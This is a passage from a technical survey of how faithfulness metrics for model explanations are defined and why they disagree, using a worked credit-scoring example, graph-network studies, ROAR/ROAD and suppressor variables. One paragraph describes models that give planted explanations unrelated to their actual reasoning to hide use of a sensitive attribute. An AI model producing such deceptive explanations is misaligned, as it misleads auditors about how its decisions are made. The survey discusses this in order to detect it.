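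Their own proof covers three metrics with one four-feature model and three explanations. The first explanation has the lowest infidelity (0, against 25.5 and 28), the second has the best sufficiency (13, against 19 and 14), and the third has the best comprehensiveness (19, against 14 and 15). The model's score never falls when a feature is added, so the result doesn't depend on an oddly behaved model. But a single reversal is enough to satisfy the definition, so it doesn't distinguish metrics that conflict constantly from those that conflict once in a million cases. Experiments are needed to measure how often they conflict in practice.

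To locate the source of a conflict, Shanklin and colleagues write every metric in the form

$$\text{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu_{x,e}}\big[\ell_{x,e}(\omega; s)\big].$$

The first component, $\nu$, determines which comparisons $\omega$ the metric makes between the original input and altered versions of it. The second, $\ell$, assesses how far the model's response to each comparison favours the explanation. The third, $\mathcal{A}$, aggregates these assessments into one number, usually their mean. Together, the three components form a faithfulness specification, $\Sigma$. The assessment may use the model only through its scores for the original and altered inputs, and the metric may not query the model any further to choose its comparisons.

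For infidelity with single removals, the comparisons are the four records with one problem reset. The assessment is the negative squared error of the explanation's prediction, so higher is better, and for A it is −4, −4, 0 and 0. The aggregation is the mean, which gives −2, A's infidelity with the sign reversed. If we replace the four comparisons with the one fully reset record and keep the same assessment and aggregation, A gets 0 and B gets −16, so the ranking of A and B reverses solely because the comparisons changed.

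Comprehensiveness uses the explanation to choose which features to remove from the record, which are the delinquency for A and the short history for B. The assessment is the resulting drop in the model's score. There is only one comparison, so averaging leaves this number unchanged. Infidelity instead tests A and B on the same altered records and, unlike comprehensiveness, uses the numerical predictions that each explanation gives for them.

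The other metrics fit the same form:

| Metric | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation | Better in the credit example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | chosen perturbations | small squared error in the predicted change | mean | B for single removals, A for three or four at once |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of fixed size reset | drops that follow summed importances | correlation | B for single removals, A for two or three at once |
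| Comprehensiveness | rationale removed | large drop | none needed | B for the top feature, A for the top two or three |
| AOPC | top features removed step by step | large drop | mean | A |
| PGI | noise in the top features | large change in either direction | mean | B |
| Sufficiency | only the rationale kept | high remaining score | none needed | A for the top one or two, B for the top three |
| Insertion area | top features restored step by step | high score | mean | A |
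| PGU | noise in the other features | small change in either direction | mean | B |

Shanklin and colleagues show that each of their reconstructions ranks every pair of explanations exactly as the original metric does. The division into three parts isn't unique, since part of a calculation can sometimes belong to either the assessment or the aggregation. The framework also leaves out metrics that change the model, for instance by retraining it without the features an explanation ranks highest.

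### Why the metrics disagree

Some disagreements arise only because papers use the same term for different quantities, as Subhash and colleagues found. But the metrics in the table are all meant to measure how accurately an explanation represents the model. Shanklin and colleagues use a distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences to describe three ways these metrics could still conflict.

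Two faithfulness metrics might disagree because their designers hold rival concepts of faithfulness. One designer might call an explanation faithful only if the model's internal computation uses the features it names, while another might require only that removing those features lowers the model's score. Or the designers might share a concept that is too general to measure and fill in the details differently. Or they might agree on exactly what to measure but use methods with different errors, as two thermometers might give different readings in the same room.

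Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second possibility, that faithfulness is incompletely specified, partly on the basis of the reconstructions. All eight metrics evaluate an explanation using the model's scores at the original and altered inputs, and this shared standard of accuracy counts against rival concepts. The case against measurement error is that each reconstruction reproduces its metric exactly, so the metrics differ in the quantity they define and not in how well they compute it.

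Both inferences are weaker than they look. The metrics share a standard partly because the framework includes only metrics that evaluate explanations using the model's scores. Someone who thinks faithfulness concerns the model's internal computation would design a metric that the framework excludes. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition suggests this view, since it refers to how the model reached its output. Two models that give the same score for every input but compute it differently would get identical values on all eight metrics.

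The exact formulas don't rule out measurement error either. A tree's height can be crudely estimated from its shadow or from the girth of its trunk. These methods also have different exact formulas, but both estimate the same height. Shanklin and colleagues reply that different instruments for one target would be meant to approximate the same set of comparisons, and these metrics aren't. But that assumes the target is already defined by a set of comparisons.

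Their other argument is better because it doesn't depend on which metrics they chose. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate, but a list of importances doesn't include one. The 2 assigned to high credit use in explanation A could mean that the score will fall by 2, that 2 is the feature's fair share of a joint effect, or just that the feature ranks below delinquency. The first claim is false for this applicant and the other two are true. A rationale could likewise mean that the prediction depends on the selected inputs or that those inputs are enough to produce it. Someone has to choose a meaning before testing the explanation, and the general requirement of accuracy doesn't determine which. Jacovi and Goldberg had made a related point in a 2021 paper, calling the requirement vague and proposing to complete it with the causal story that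 people attribute to the explanation.

### Could one metric still be the right one?

If only one metric is correct, one of the conflicting values above must be an error. It is difficult to say which, because the credit model's formula is known and the calculations involve no sampling. B perfectly predicts the effect of removing each feature on its own, and A perfectly predicts the effect of removing all the features together.

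Using every comparison with equal weight, instead of choosing among them, is still a choice of specification, and not an obviously good one. There are 15 ways to reset at least one of the applicant's four problems. With equal weight on each, infidelity is 2.13 for A and 4.27 for B, so A scores better. But the lowest possible infidelity is 1.28, for an explanation that gives 2.4 to the short history, 2.4 to the high credit use, 3.4 to the delinquency and 2.9 to the inquiries. The 3.4 is wrong on any ordinary reading, because resetting the delinquency lowers the applicant's score by exactly 3 whatever else is in the file. Overstating the delinquency reduces infidelity only because it offsets errors elsewhere in the explanation.

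The view is right about some cases, though, because a calculation can go wrong even after its specification is fixed. Bhatt and colleagues estimate their correlation from a random sample of feature sets and concede that the estimate may be inaccurate. More comparisons would reduce that error, regardless of what faithfulness means. The example by Rawal and colleagues is harder to classify. PGI with narrow noise fails if it is meant to show which features the model uses, but if it is meant to show which features matter for small changes around the point (2, 2), the near-tie is correct because neither feature matters for such changes.

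A metric can also fail to measure what its designers intended. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) identifies this failure in metrics for graph neural networks. These models take a network of linked nodes as input, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and in each layer every node receives information from its neighbours. An explanation is a subgraph, the part of the graph that supposedly mattered.

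They consider a chain of nodes and a one-layer model, so only the first link can affect the prediction for the first node. One explanation contains just that link, and another contains the entire chain. Several common metrics of necessity, which like comprehensiveness measure how much removal matters, delete the whole explanation. Deleting either explanation removes the first node's only relevant link, so both get the same value, however many irrelevant links the second contains.

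Azzolin and colleagues suggest instead deleting a fixed number of links from the explanation, so that the more irrelevant links it contains, the less likely a deletion is to hit a relevant one. On an artificial dataset, they compared explanations containing the top 30% of links with bloated ones containing the top 90%. An existing metric rated the bloated ones slightly better, at 21 out of 100 against 18, while the revised metric gave them 34 against 54. The existing metric was meant to check that the links in an explanation were needed, so it wasn't testing a different but equally reasonable claim here.

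### Could faithfulness be the wrong goal?

Azzolin and colleagues also prove that, for a large class of graph networks, strictly faithful explanations contain no information about what the model has learned. They call an explanation strictly faithful if it is both strictly sufficient, meaning that no change to the rest of the graph changes the output, and strictly necessary, meaning that every change to the explanation changes it.

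The class consists of ordinary networks that are injective, meaning that different inputs always produce different internal representations. In such a network, every node that can send information to the prediction has some effect on it. If the network has three layers and classifies a single node, the only strictly faithful explanation is everything within three steps of that node. If it classifies a whole graph, the only strictly faithful explanation is the whole graph. Neither explanation depends on what the network learned in training.

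The credit model behaves the same way. Resetting any of the applicant's four problems lowers her score, so a strictly faithful rationale has to name all four. It would still name all four if the weights on delinquency and inquiries were swapped, or if the joint penalty were 40 instead of 4.

The result counts against strict faithfulness as a design goal for these models, but the proof uses an all-or-nothing standard, which Jacovi and Goldberg had already rejected. Azzolin and colleagues note that one could settle for smaller explanations that are faithful enough. The proof also covers only explanations that name parts of the input without weighting them. A and B both name all four features, but a reader can still learn something about the model from their numbers.

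Azzolin and colleagues don't reject faithfulness in general either. Their theorem doesn't cover modular networks, in which one part selects a subgraph and another part makes the prediction from it. A strictly faithful explanation of such a network can be small and informative, although in popular designs information from the rest of the graph leaks into the prediction. One simple fix, building the final summary of the graph from the selected subgraph only, improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 tests on datasets where a small explanation made sense. Azzolin and colleagues also prove that a modular network meant to work in new settings can't be fully reliable there if changes outside its selected subgraph can still alter the prediction. Such a network therefore needs faithfulness, at least in the sense of sufficiency, to work as intended.

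Their findings mostly support Shanklin and colleagues on the disagreement between metrics. They describe graph metrics by how each measures a change in output and which alterations it allows, and prove that a different choice of alterations can move a metric's value across its entire range. Their experimental evidence is weaker. Changing the alterations reversed the ranking of two networks on the artificial dataset, but the gaps were only 2 or 3 points out of 100, about as large as the variation between training runs.

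They therefore warn that a faithfulness value means little unless the provider of the explanation discloses how the metric altered the input. A lender who preferred B could truthfully report an infidelity of 0 by removing one feature at a time, and one who preferred A could report the same value by removing all the features at once.

Disclosure won't help if the metric can't detect the problem. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that modular networks can make the best possible predictions while giving explanations unrelated to how they made those predictions. An attacker can plant such explanations to hide the use of a sensitive attribute, but they can also arise unintentionally. Most existing faithfulness metrics can miss them, so the paper proposes a new one that reliably marks them as unfaithful. An explanation unrelated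 to the model's reasoning is unfaithful under any interpretation of the term, so incomplete specification doesn't justify a metric that rates it as faithful.

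## Deciding how to take a feature away

Every faithfulness metric described so far compares the model's output with and without some of the features. Evaluators need this comparison because a list of importances doesn't predict any output by itself, as Subhash and colleagues note. But most models can't run with a feature missing. The credit formula needs a number for the short history, and an image classifier needs a colour for every pixel. The evaluator therefore has to replace the feature's value with another, and the model responds to the new value as well as to the loss of the old one.

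### What to put in the gap

The calculations so far reset features to a clean record. To see what other replacements do, suppose a short history (H) and high credit use (U) almost always occur together. Of every 100 customers, 49 have both problems, 49 have neither, one has only a short history and one has only high credit use. Twenty of the 100 have a past delinquency (D), which is unrelated to everything else.

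Let $x_S$ be the applicant's values for the features the evaluator keeps, $\bar S$ the features to remove, $x'$ the baseline and $X$ a randomly chosen customer. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three definitions of the output when only the features in $S$ are present:

$$v_{\text{fixed}} = s(x_S, x'_{\bar S}), \qquad v_{\text{marginal}} = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}} = \mathbb{E}\big[s(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

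Replacing a feature with a fixed value shows what the model would output for a record that differs from the applicant's only in that feature. Replacing her short history this way gives a score of 5.5. But a fixed value similar to the original can hide the feature's importance, as when black pixels replace a magpie's black feathers.

Marginal replacement draws the feature's value from other customers and averages the resulting scores. Half of all customers have a short history, so the applicant's expected score is 7.5. This shows how much her history matters compared with a typical customer's, and it no longer depends on a single baseline. But the method ignores the rest of her record, so half of the draws combine a long history with high credit use, a combination that only one customer in 100 has.

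Conditional replacement draws the value only from customers who match the applicant on everything else. Among customers with high credit use, 49 in 50 also have a short history, so her expected score is 9.42. That is the best guess of her score for someone who knows everything in her file except the length of her history. The artificial records are now realistic, but with many features, hardly any customers match her exactly. The evaluator then needs a second model to estimate the missing values, and that model's errors affect the metric value.

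Images can also be blurred. Blurring a region shows whether the classifier needs the fine detail there, but it leaves large shapes and colours visible and barely changes a patch of clear sky. Inpainting fills a region from its surroundings instead. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) used a simple version of it to avoid visual artefacts when removing pixels in order of importance.

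The choice can reverse a verdict. Top-1 comprehensiveness removes the delinquency for explanation A and the short history for explanation B.

| Replacement | Drop without delinquency (A) | Drop without short history (B) | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record | 3 | 4 | B |
| Values from random customers | 2.4 | 2 | A |
| Values from matching customers | 2.4 | 0.08 | A |

Every row uses the same model, metric and two explanations. The last two rows give the same result for the delinquency because it is unrelated to the other features. Sarpong and Commey point out that marginal and conditional replacement are the same only when all the features are independent.

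This kind of metric therefore requires choosing the order in which to remove features and what to replace them with. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) argues for separating these two choices.

### When the output changes because the input is strange

These records contain almost no customers with both high credit use and a long history. The credit formula still works for such a customer because it covers every case, but a model trained on the records had very few examples like her to learn from.

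In the extreme case, the two problems always occur together, and the joint penalty $4HU$ fits the records exactly as well as $4U$, $2H + 2U$ or even $4HU + 10U(1-H)$. If the evaluator resets the applicant's short history, the score drops by 4 under the first formula, stays the same under the second, drops by 2 under the third and rises by 6 under the fourth. The result therefore depends on which formula the model happened to learn in training. Researchers call inputs like the one created by this reset off-manifold or out-of-distribution, because they are unlike the real data.

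In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with the average colour. The accuracy of a classifier trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new classifier trained on images degraded in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there, so the first classifier failed mainly because the degraded images were unfamiliar.

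The usual argument is that, without retraining, nobody can tell whether an output fell because the input lost information or because the altered input was unlike the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this argument incomplete. They say the cause is unambiguous for a given trained model, because replacing the features is what changed the output, and a model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

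Their own argument is that people expect an explanation to show what the model has learned from data to treat as evidence, but on off-manifold inputs the output depends heavily on the random starting weights and on settings that the designer chose for other reasons. In their example, a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and the evaluator removes a word by replacing it with a special mask symbol. Every comparison then uses the model's output for the mask symbol alone, an input the model never saw in training. Importances and metric values computed this way therefore partly reflect the starting weights.

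This is a good reason to avoid off-manifold inputs when the aim is to find out what the model learned, but it doesn't apply to everyone. Our applicant could pay off her cards next month while her history is still short. She would then be one of the rare customers, and she would need to know how the lender's model scores her, however arbitrary that score is.

One response is to look for a replacement that removes a lot of information while keeping the input realistic. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares replacements for images on both counts and finds that those that remove information more efficiently also make the images strange sooner. It measures removal by how far the classifier's score falls, but a strange image can also lower the score, so the two properties are not measured entirely separately. The paper also identifies a problem with insertion curves. They start from an image that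 is already strange, so they give higher scores to explainers whose first few pixels make the image more familiar to the model, whether or not those pixels mattered most in the original image.

### Retraining without the top features

Hooker and colleagues' remedy was to make the degraded images familiar. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Explain every image in the training and test sets with the explainer under evaluation.
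2. Replace the most important 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new classifiers from scratch on the altered training images, five for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the explainer.

They applied this to 18 explainers on three image datasets. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and the related method guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels, and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of a gradient-based explanation, did far better than random.

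ROAR tests different models from the one the explanation describes. Hooker and colleagues concede this, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information.

Redundancy is a serious problem in the credit example. A model retrained without the short history would assign most of the 4 points to high credit use alone, because a customer with one problem almost certainly has the other, and its accuracy would barely fall. The same would happen if the lender removed high credit use instead, so ROAR would rate each feature as unimportant even though the lender's model assigns 4 points to the pair. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing increasing shares of the features and watching for a sudden fall in accuracy once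 every copy of the information has gone. This can reveal the redundancy, but not which copy the original model used.

Hooker and colleagues' own test on artificial data shows the same gap. Only four of its 16 features carry information about the target, and a deliberately wrong ranking puts the other twelve first. Without retraining, removing features in this order quickly lowers a linear model's accuracy, so the wrong ranking looks good. With retraining, accuracy holds until all twelve are gone. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR. But all 16 features share a common source of noise, and a least-squares model will generally put weight on the twelve to cancel it. (Statisticians call such features suppressor variables.) The original model therefore did use the twelve, even though ROAR correctly showed that a new model could manage without them.

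*GANMEX* (2020) similarly objects that ROAR indicates how well an explainer finds the dataset's key features, whereas metrics that keep the model fixed measure that particular model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised 2026) gives a proof by example. The data consist of two coin flips, and the label equals the first. An explainer names one flip or the other depending on the model. If we ignore its answer and always name the first flip, the explanation contains no information about the model, but the ROAR result improves because removing that flip always removes all information about the label.

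### Hiding the removal

Retraining also gives the new classifier an extra clue, because if every removed pixel has the same colour, it can detect where pixels are missing, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) remarked. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues measured how much these positions reveal about an image's class. They trained a classifier on the masks alone, which are black-and-white maps of the pixels an explainer had selected. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images.

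They trace the effect with information theory. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after removal, and let $I$ stand for the information that one quantity carries about another. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third offsets the second, but it is zero if the mask is plainly visible in the altered image, because knowing the mask then adds no information. An explainer that outlines the object precisely can then get a bad result, because the new classifier can recognize the object from its outline.

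Rong and colleagues therefore make the removal hard to detect. They assume that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, this gives a system of equations, which they solve for all the missing pixels at once. They then add a little noise so that a classifier can't learn to recognise the averages.

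To test the method, they ranked eight explainers twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once removing the least important first. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour and retrained the model, the two rankings were uncorrelated (−0.01). With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. The new filling also made retraining nearly unnecessary. When the most important pixels went first, it raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84. They call the version without retraining ROAD (remove and debias). It evaluated one explainer in 33 seconds, while ROAR took about 65 minutes.

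Agreement between removal orders is only indirect evidence that the rankings are right. The two orders are similar to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which can legitimately disagree, and Rong and colleagues say that perfect agreement might not be desirable. The method also depends on neighbouring pixels having similar colours, and a credit record has no such neighbours to average.

Evaluators still use ROAD. *H-Sets* (2026), which introduces an explainer for images, chose it because insertion and deletion create artefacts and ROAR takes too much computation. But the revised paper by Song and colleagues gives a reason for caution with both ROAR and ROAD. They blurred the explanations without using the model or the image, then reran the benchmarks. Gaussian blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. A second smoothing method improved them in 74 and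 76, respectively.

Blurring an explanation can't add information about the model, but that alone doesn't prove the benchmarks wrong, because smoothing can make a noisy measurement more accurate without new data. A second experiment is stronger evidence against them. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph in two ways, both without regard to the model or the bird. A retrained classifier reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle, so compact masks score well on the benchmarks even when they are arbitrary.

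This casts some doubt on the best-known finding from ROAR. Hooker and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the weaker explainers selected scattered pixels, as did their random control. The shape of the masks could explain part of the difference, but we don't know how much, because Song and colleagues worked with other datasets.

### Training the model to expect gaps

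Before explaining a model, Hase and colleagues train it on incomplete texts as well as full ones. For each batch of training texts, they add a copy that keeps the same labels but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. The model therefore learns to handle incomplete texts like those a metric creates later. Unlike in ROAR, the model that makes the predictions is also the model under test.

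The new training lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. When the researchers removed random words, models with this training were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary models. The metric values also changed. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the researchers searched through random selections of words for the fragments that best preserved the model's confidence. The ordinary model was 1.5 points more confident on these fragments than on the full text, while the model with the new training was 15.4 points less confident. The ordinary model's good sufficiency value was thus partly due to unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme.

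Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the input of already trained models. Hiding a word from the model's attention mechanism or replacing it with a mask symbol preserved accuracy best. Averaging over words that a language model considered likely in that position, an approximation of conditional replacement, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. They infer that the filled-in texts were more unfamiliar to the model. But a likely word can also change the meaning of a sentence, which lowers accuracy even if the text is ordinary.

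A lender can adopt this training only if it is willing to change its model. An auditor examining a model already in use can't adopt it, because the explanation would then describe the new model.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) is a framework designed to withstand the shift to unfamiliar inputs. To test it, one explainer's explanations were corrupted by increasing amounts, so that the correct ranking was known in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking more consistently than existing metrics on images, time series and text. But a corrupted explanation is worse than the original on nearly any view of faithfulness, so the experiment doesn't show how the metric should rank explanations such as A and B, which both describe the model correctly but in different senses.

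### Credit for a feature the model never reads

Conditional replacement seems to solve the problem of strange inputs without changing the model, but it has a drawback when one feature reveals another. Suppose the lender's records have a fifth field that shows whether the customer has received a letter from a collection agency, and the credit formula ignores this field. The agency writes to every customer with a past delinquency and to nobody else.

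Delinquency adds 3 points to the applicant's score. Since 20% of customers have one, it adds 0.6 to the average score, which leaves 2.4 to explain. Once we know about the letter, we also know about the delinquency, so whichever field comes first accounts for the whole 2.4 and the other adds nothing. With conditional replacement, each field therefore gets a Shapley value of 1.2. With fixed or marginal replacement, the letter gets 0, because changing it never changes the score.

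Metrics have the same problem. If the evaluator keeps only the letter and fills in the other features conditional on it, the delinquency is always restored. An explanation that names only the letter therefore gets the same sufficiency value as one that names only the delinquency. Comprehensiveness doesn't help either, because removing only the delinquency doesn't lower the expected score if the letter is kept.

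This is an error for someone who wants to know which fields the formula uses, but not for an auditor who suspects discrimination. If the unused field were the customer's ethnic group, and the formula used a postcode that closely tracked it, conditional replacement would reveal that ethnic group predicts the score. Fixed replacement would give ethnic group an importance of 0, which correctly shows that the formula doesn't use it but could easily lead the auditor to conclude that there is no discrimination.

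To tell apart two features that always occur together, an evaluator needs a case in which they differ, and no such case is realistic. Better filling methods therefore can't resolve the dilemma. Retraining the model or training it on inputs with missing features doesn't resolve it either, because the model learns to infer a missing feature from the ones that remain, and the results move towards those of conditional replacement.

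### Which choices are technical

Experiments can settle some of these choices, because some options are better regardless of what the evaluator wants to know. More random draws give a more precise average. A more accurate model of the missing values improves conditional replacement, and a filling that reveals the shape of the mask distorts a retrained classifier's accuracy.

Whether to break the link between features that occur together depends on the question being asked, so no experiment can settle it. The applicant who plans to pay off her cards needs the feature replaced with the fixed value her record would then have. The right baseline for a lender's official notice depends on what the notice is for. An auditor who wants to know which fields a formula uses also has to vary them separately, even though this produces some strange inputs. A hospital deciding which measurements to stop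 collecting would retrain its model anyway, so the main objection to ROAR doesn't apply in that case.

An evaluator who is unsure which replacement to use can try several. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scores explainers with two replacements, because insertion and deletion curves are sensitive to such settings. The choice matters less if the ranking of explainers stays the same. If the ranking changes, as it does for A and B, the evaluator has to decide which question to ask or use a metric that needs no artificial inputs, such as AXE, by Rawal and colleagues.

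## Finding cases where the right explanation is known

An evaluator can test an explanation without altering inputs by comparing it with one already known to be right, called a reference explanation or ground truth. Real applications don't come with one, so researchers build cases where the right explanation is known.

A known model isn't enough for this, as explanations A and B show. Someone must also decide what the importances claim.

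| Source of the reference | What the evaluator knows | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients of a linear model | the model's formula | the explanation may report some other quantity |
| Synthetic data | how the labels arose | the model may have learned a different rule |
| Human annotations | what people consider relevant | the model may use something else |
| Features planted in real data | which features can predict the labels | the planted feature may be unlike natural ones |
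| Relations that must hold | how one result should constrain another | a consistent explanation may still be wrong |

### Reading the answer off a linear model

In OpenXAI, Agarwal and colleagues train logistic regressions, in which the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features. They treat the weights as the right explanation of every prediction and measure how closely each explainer agrees with them. On HELOC, a credit dataset with 23 features, the gradient has a feature agreement of 1.000 (averaged over all values of $k$), LIME has 0.910, and SHAP has 0.195, barely above the 0.149 of a random list.

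Rawal and colleagues argue that SHAP appears to explain one of the simplest models in use poorly because of the reference it is compared with. That reference is the model's coefficients, which are the same for every applicant. A single global explanation therefore scores well, whereas local explanations should be free to differ from case to case.

We can test this objection on their own example, a model with coefficients 0.7 for $X_1$ and 0.3 for $X_2$.

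| Input $(X_1, X_2)$ | Slopes | Contributions relative to a baseline of (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| (1, 5) | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.7, 0.3 | 0, 0.3 |

A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so an explainer meant to report slopes should give the same answer for every input. Contributions, however, change with the input. For the second input, a correct list of contributions puts $X_2$ first, and comparing it with the coefficients would count it as wrong. The objection therefore holds for SHAP, which reports contributions, but not for the gradient. The right reference for contributions is each coefficient times the feature's distance from the baseline, which is just as easy to compute.

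An explainer's agreement score on HELOC depends mostly on what it is meant to report. Gradient times input, which also reports contributions, scores 0.205, about the same as SHAP. Integrated Gradients looks like an exception, because its usual form reports contributions but it scores a perfect 1.000. It would get this score if OpenXAI's version leaves out the final multiplication by the difference between the input and the baseline, because the average slope of a logistic regression is always proportional to its coefficients.

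Rawal and colleagues also criticize OpenXAI's agreement measures, which use only the order and signs of the importances. All explanations that give $X_1$ and $X_2$ positive importances, with the larger one for $X_1$, therefore get the same values. Those values would also be the same whether the model's coefficients were 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98. Comparing the numbers themselves would fix this, provided the explanation and the reference are on the same scale.

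### Generating the data

Researchers often test explainers by training a neural network on data generated by a known rule, then comparing the explanations with that rule. But the network may learn a different rule. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of labels that depend only on features A and B, where A is correlated with C, and B with D. A network could predict well from C and D, and an explanation that correctly named them would then be marked wrong. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) finds this weakness in several benchmarks for tabular data, and notes that others work only for particular explainers.

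Agarwal and colleagues try to close the gap with a data generator called SynthGauss. It draws points in clusters that lie far apart, with independent features inside each cluster. For each cluster, it randomly chooses which features influence the label and how strongly. The chosen features are the reference explanation for every point in the cluster. They prove that the most accurate model on such data follows the reference.

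Real training may not find the most accurate model, though. A model also needs the features that separate the clusters, because it must identify a point's cluster before it can apply that cluster's rule, yet the reference may list those features as irrelevant. An explainer that resets one of them to a distant baseline moves the point out of its cluster and is penalized for correctly reporting that the output changes.

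Independence also leaves out a difficult case where a model has a good reason to use a feature that carries no information about the target.

### A feature that helps without being informative

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, build the case from two features. The target $Y$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first feature is the target plus noise, and the second is noise alone:

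$$X_1 = Y + N_1, \qquad X_2 = N_2 .$$

Let $N_1$ have a variance of 0.8 and $N_2$ a variance of 0.5, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. Guessing the target from $X_2$ is no better than tossing a coin. But $X_2$ reveals much of the noise in $X_1$, so a model can subtract it. With $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the standard deviations of the noise and $c$ for the correlation, the best linear model is $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ with

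$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}} .$$

(The factor $\alpha$ only fixes the scale.) Here $c\,s_1/s_2$ is 1.012, so the informative feature gets a weight of 0.70 and the uninformative one gets −0.71. The uninformative feature's weight is larger in absolute value, even though that feature is unrelated to the target. Including it raises the share of cases classified correctly from 87% with $X_1$ alone to 97%.

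Such a feature is a suppressor variable, like the twelve in the artificial data used to test ROAR. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a good model subtracts the blood pressure typical for the patient's age. A doctor who sees that age has high importance may wrongly conclude that age affects the disease or that the model is faulty.

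They therefore propose the statistical association property. An explainer has it if a feature receives importance only when that feature, taken by itself, is statistically associated with the target:

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y .$$

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out what common explainers do with this kind of data. The gradient is the list of weights, so it gives the suppressor −0.71. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients also give it some importance. Removal metrics don't detect the problem. Setting $X_2$ to its average of 0 lowers accuracy from 97% back to 87%, so a metric that rewards such drops will favour an explanation that marks the suppressor as important. Pattern, which uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, correctly gives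 the suppressor no importance. The covariance for $X_2$ is exactly 0 because the model subtracts only the part of the noise that the two features share.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) show the same behaviour on a larger scale in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class affected pixels in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right, so the upper right could help a model only by revealing the noise in the upper left. They trained linear classifiers and checked whether each explainer gave more importance to the class-related pixels than to the others. Their main measure is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating the two groups of pixels.

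When the signal was strong enough for near-perfect classification, Pattern and three related methods came close to 1. LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and records the loss of accuracy, levelled off at around 0.6. SHAP was in between. Some methods gave more importance to the upper right corner, which contains no information about the class, than to the lower left, where class information is the only thing of note.

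Pattern did well partly because the benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is associated with the class, and Pattern measures something very close to that association. The two neural-network versions of Pattern also produced nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole dataset, which would be little use to an applicant asking about her own case. Wilming and colleagues don't claim that the figures hold elsewhere, since nobody knows how strongly suppressors affect explanations in practice.

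### The model or the data

One could reply that an explanation of a model should describe the model. The classifier above multiplies $X_2$ by −0.71, so editing $X_2$ in a record while leaving $X_1$ alone changes the output. An explanation that gives $X_2$ an importance of 0 would not have predicted that change.

Chen and colleagues discuss this choice for Shapley values in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They call the values true to the model under marginal replacement and true to the data under conditional replacement, and use two real applications to argue that neither is always right. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice in these terms.

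A method can be true to the data in this sense and still lack the statistical association property. Haufe and colleagues list SHAP with conditional replacement among the methods that credit suppressors. $X_2$ alone gives no information about the model's output, but it does once $X_1$ is known. The Shapley value averages over both orders of adding the two features, so $X_2$ receives credit.

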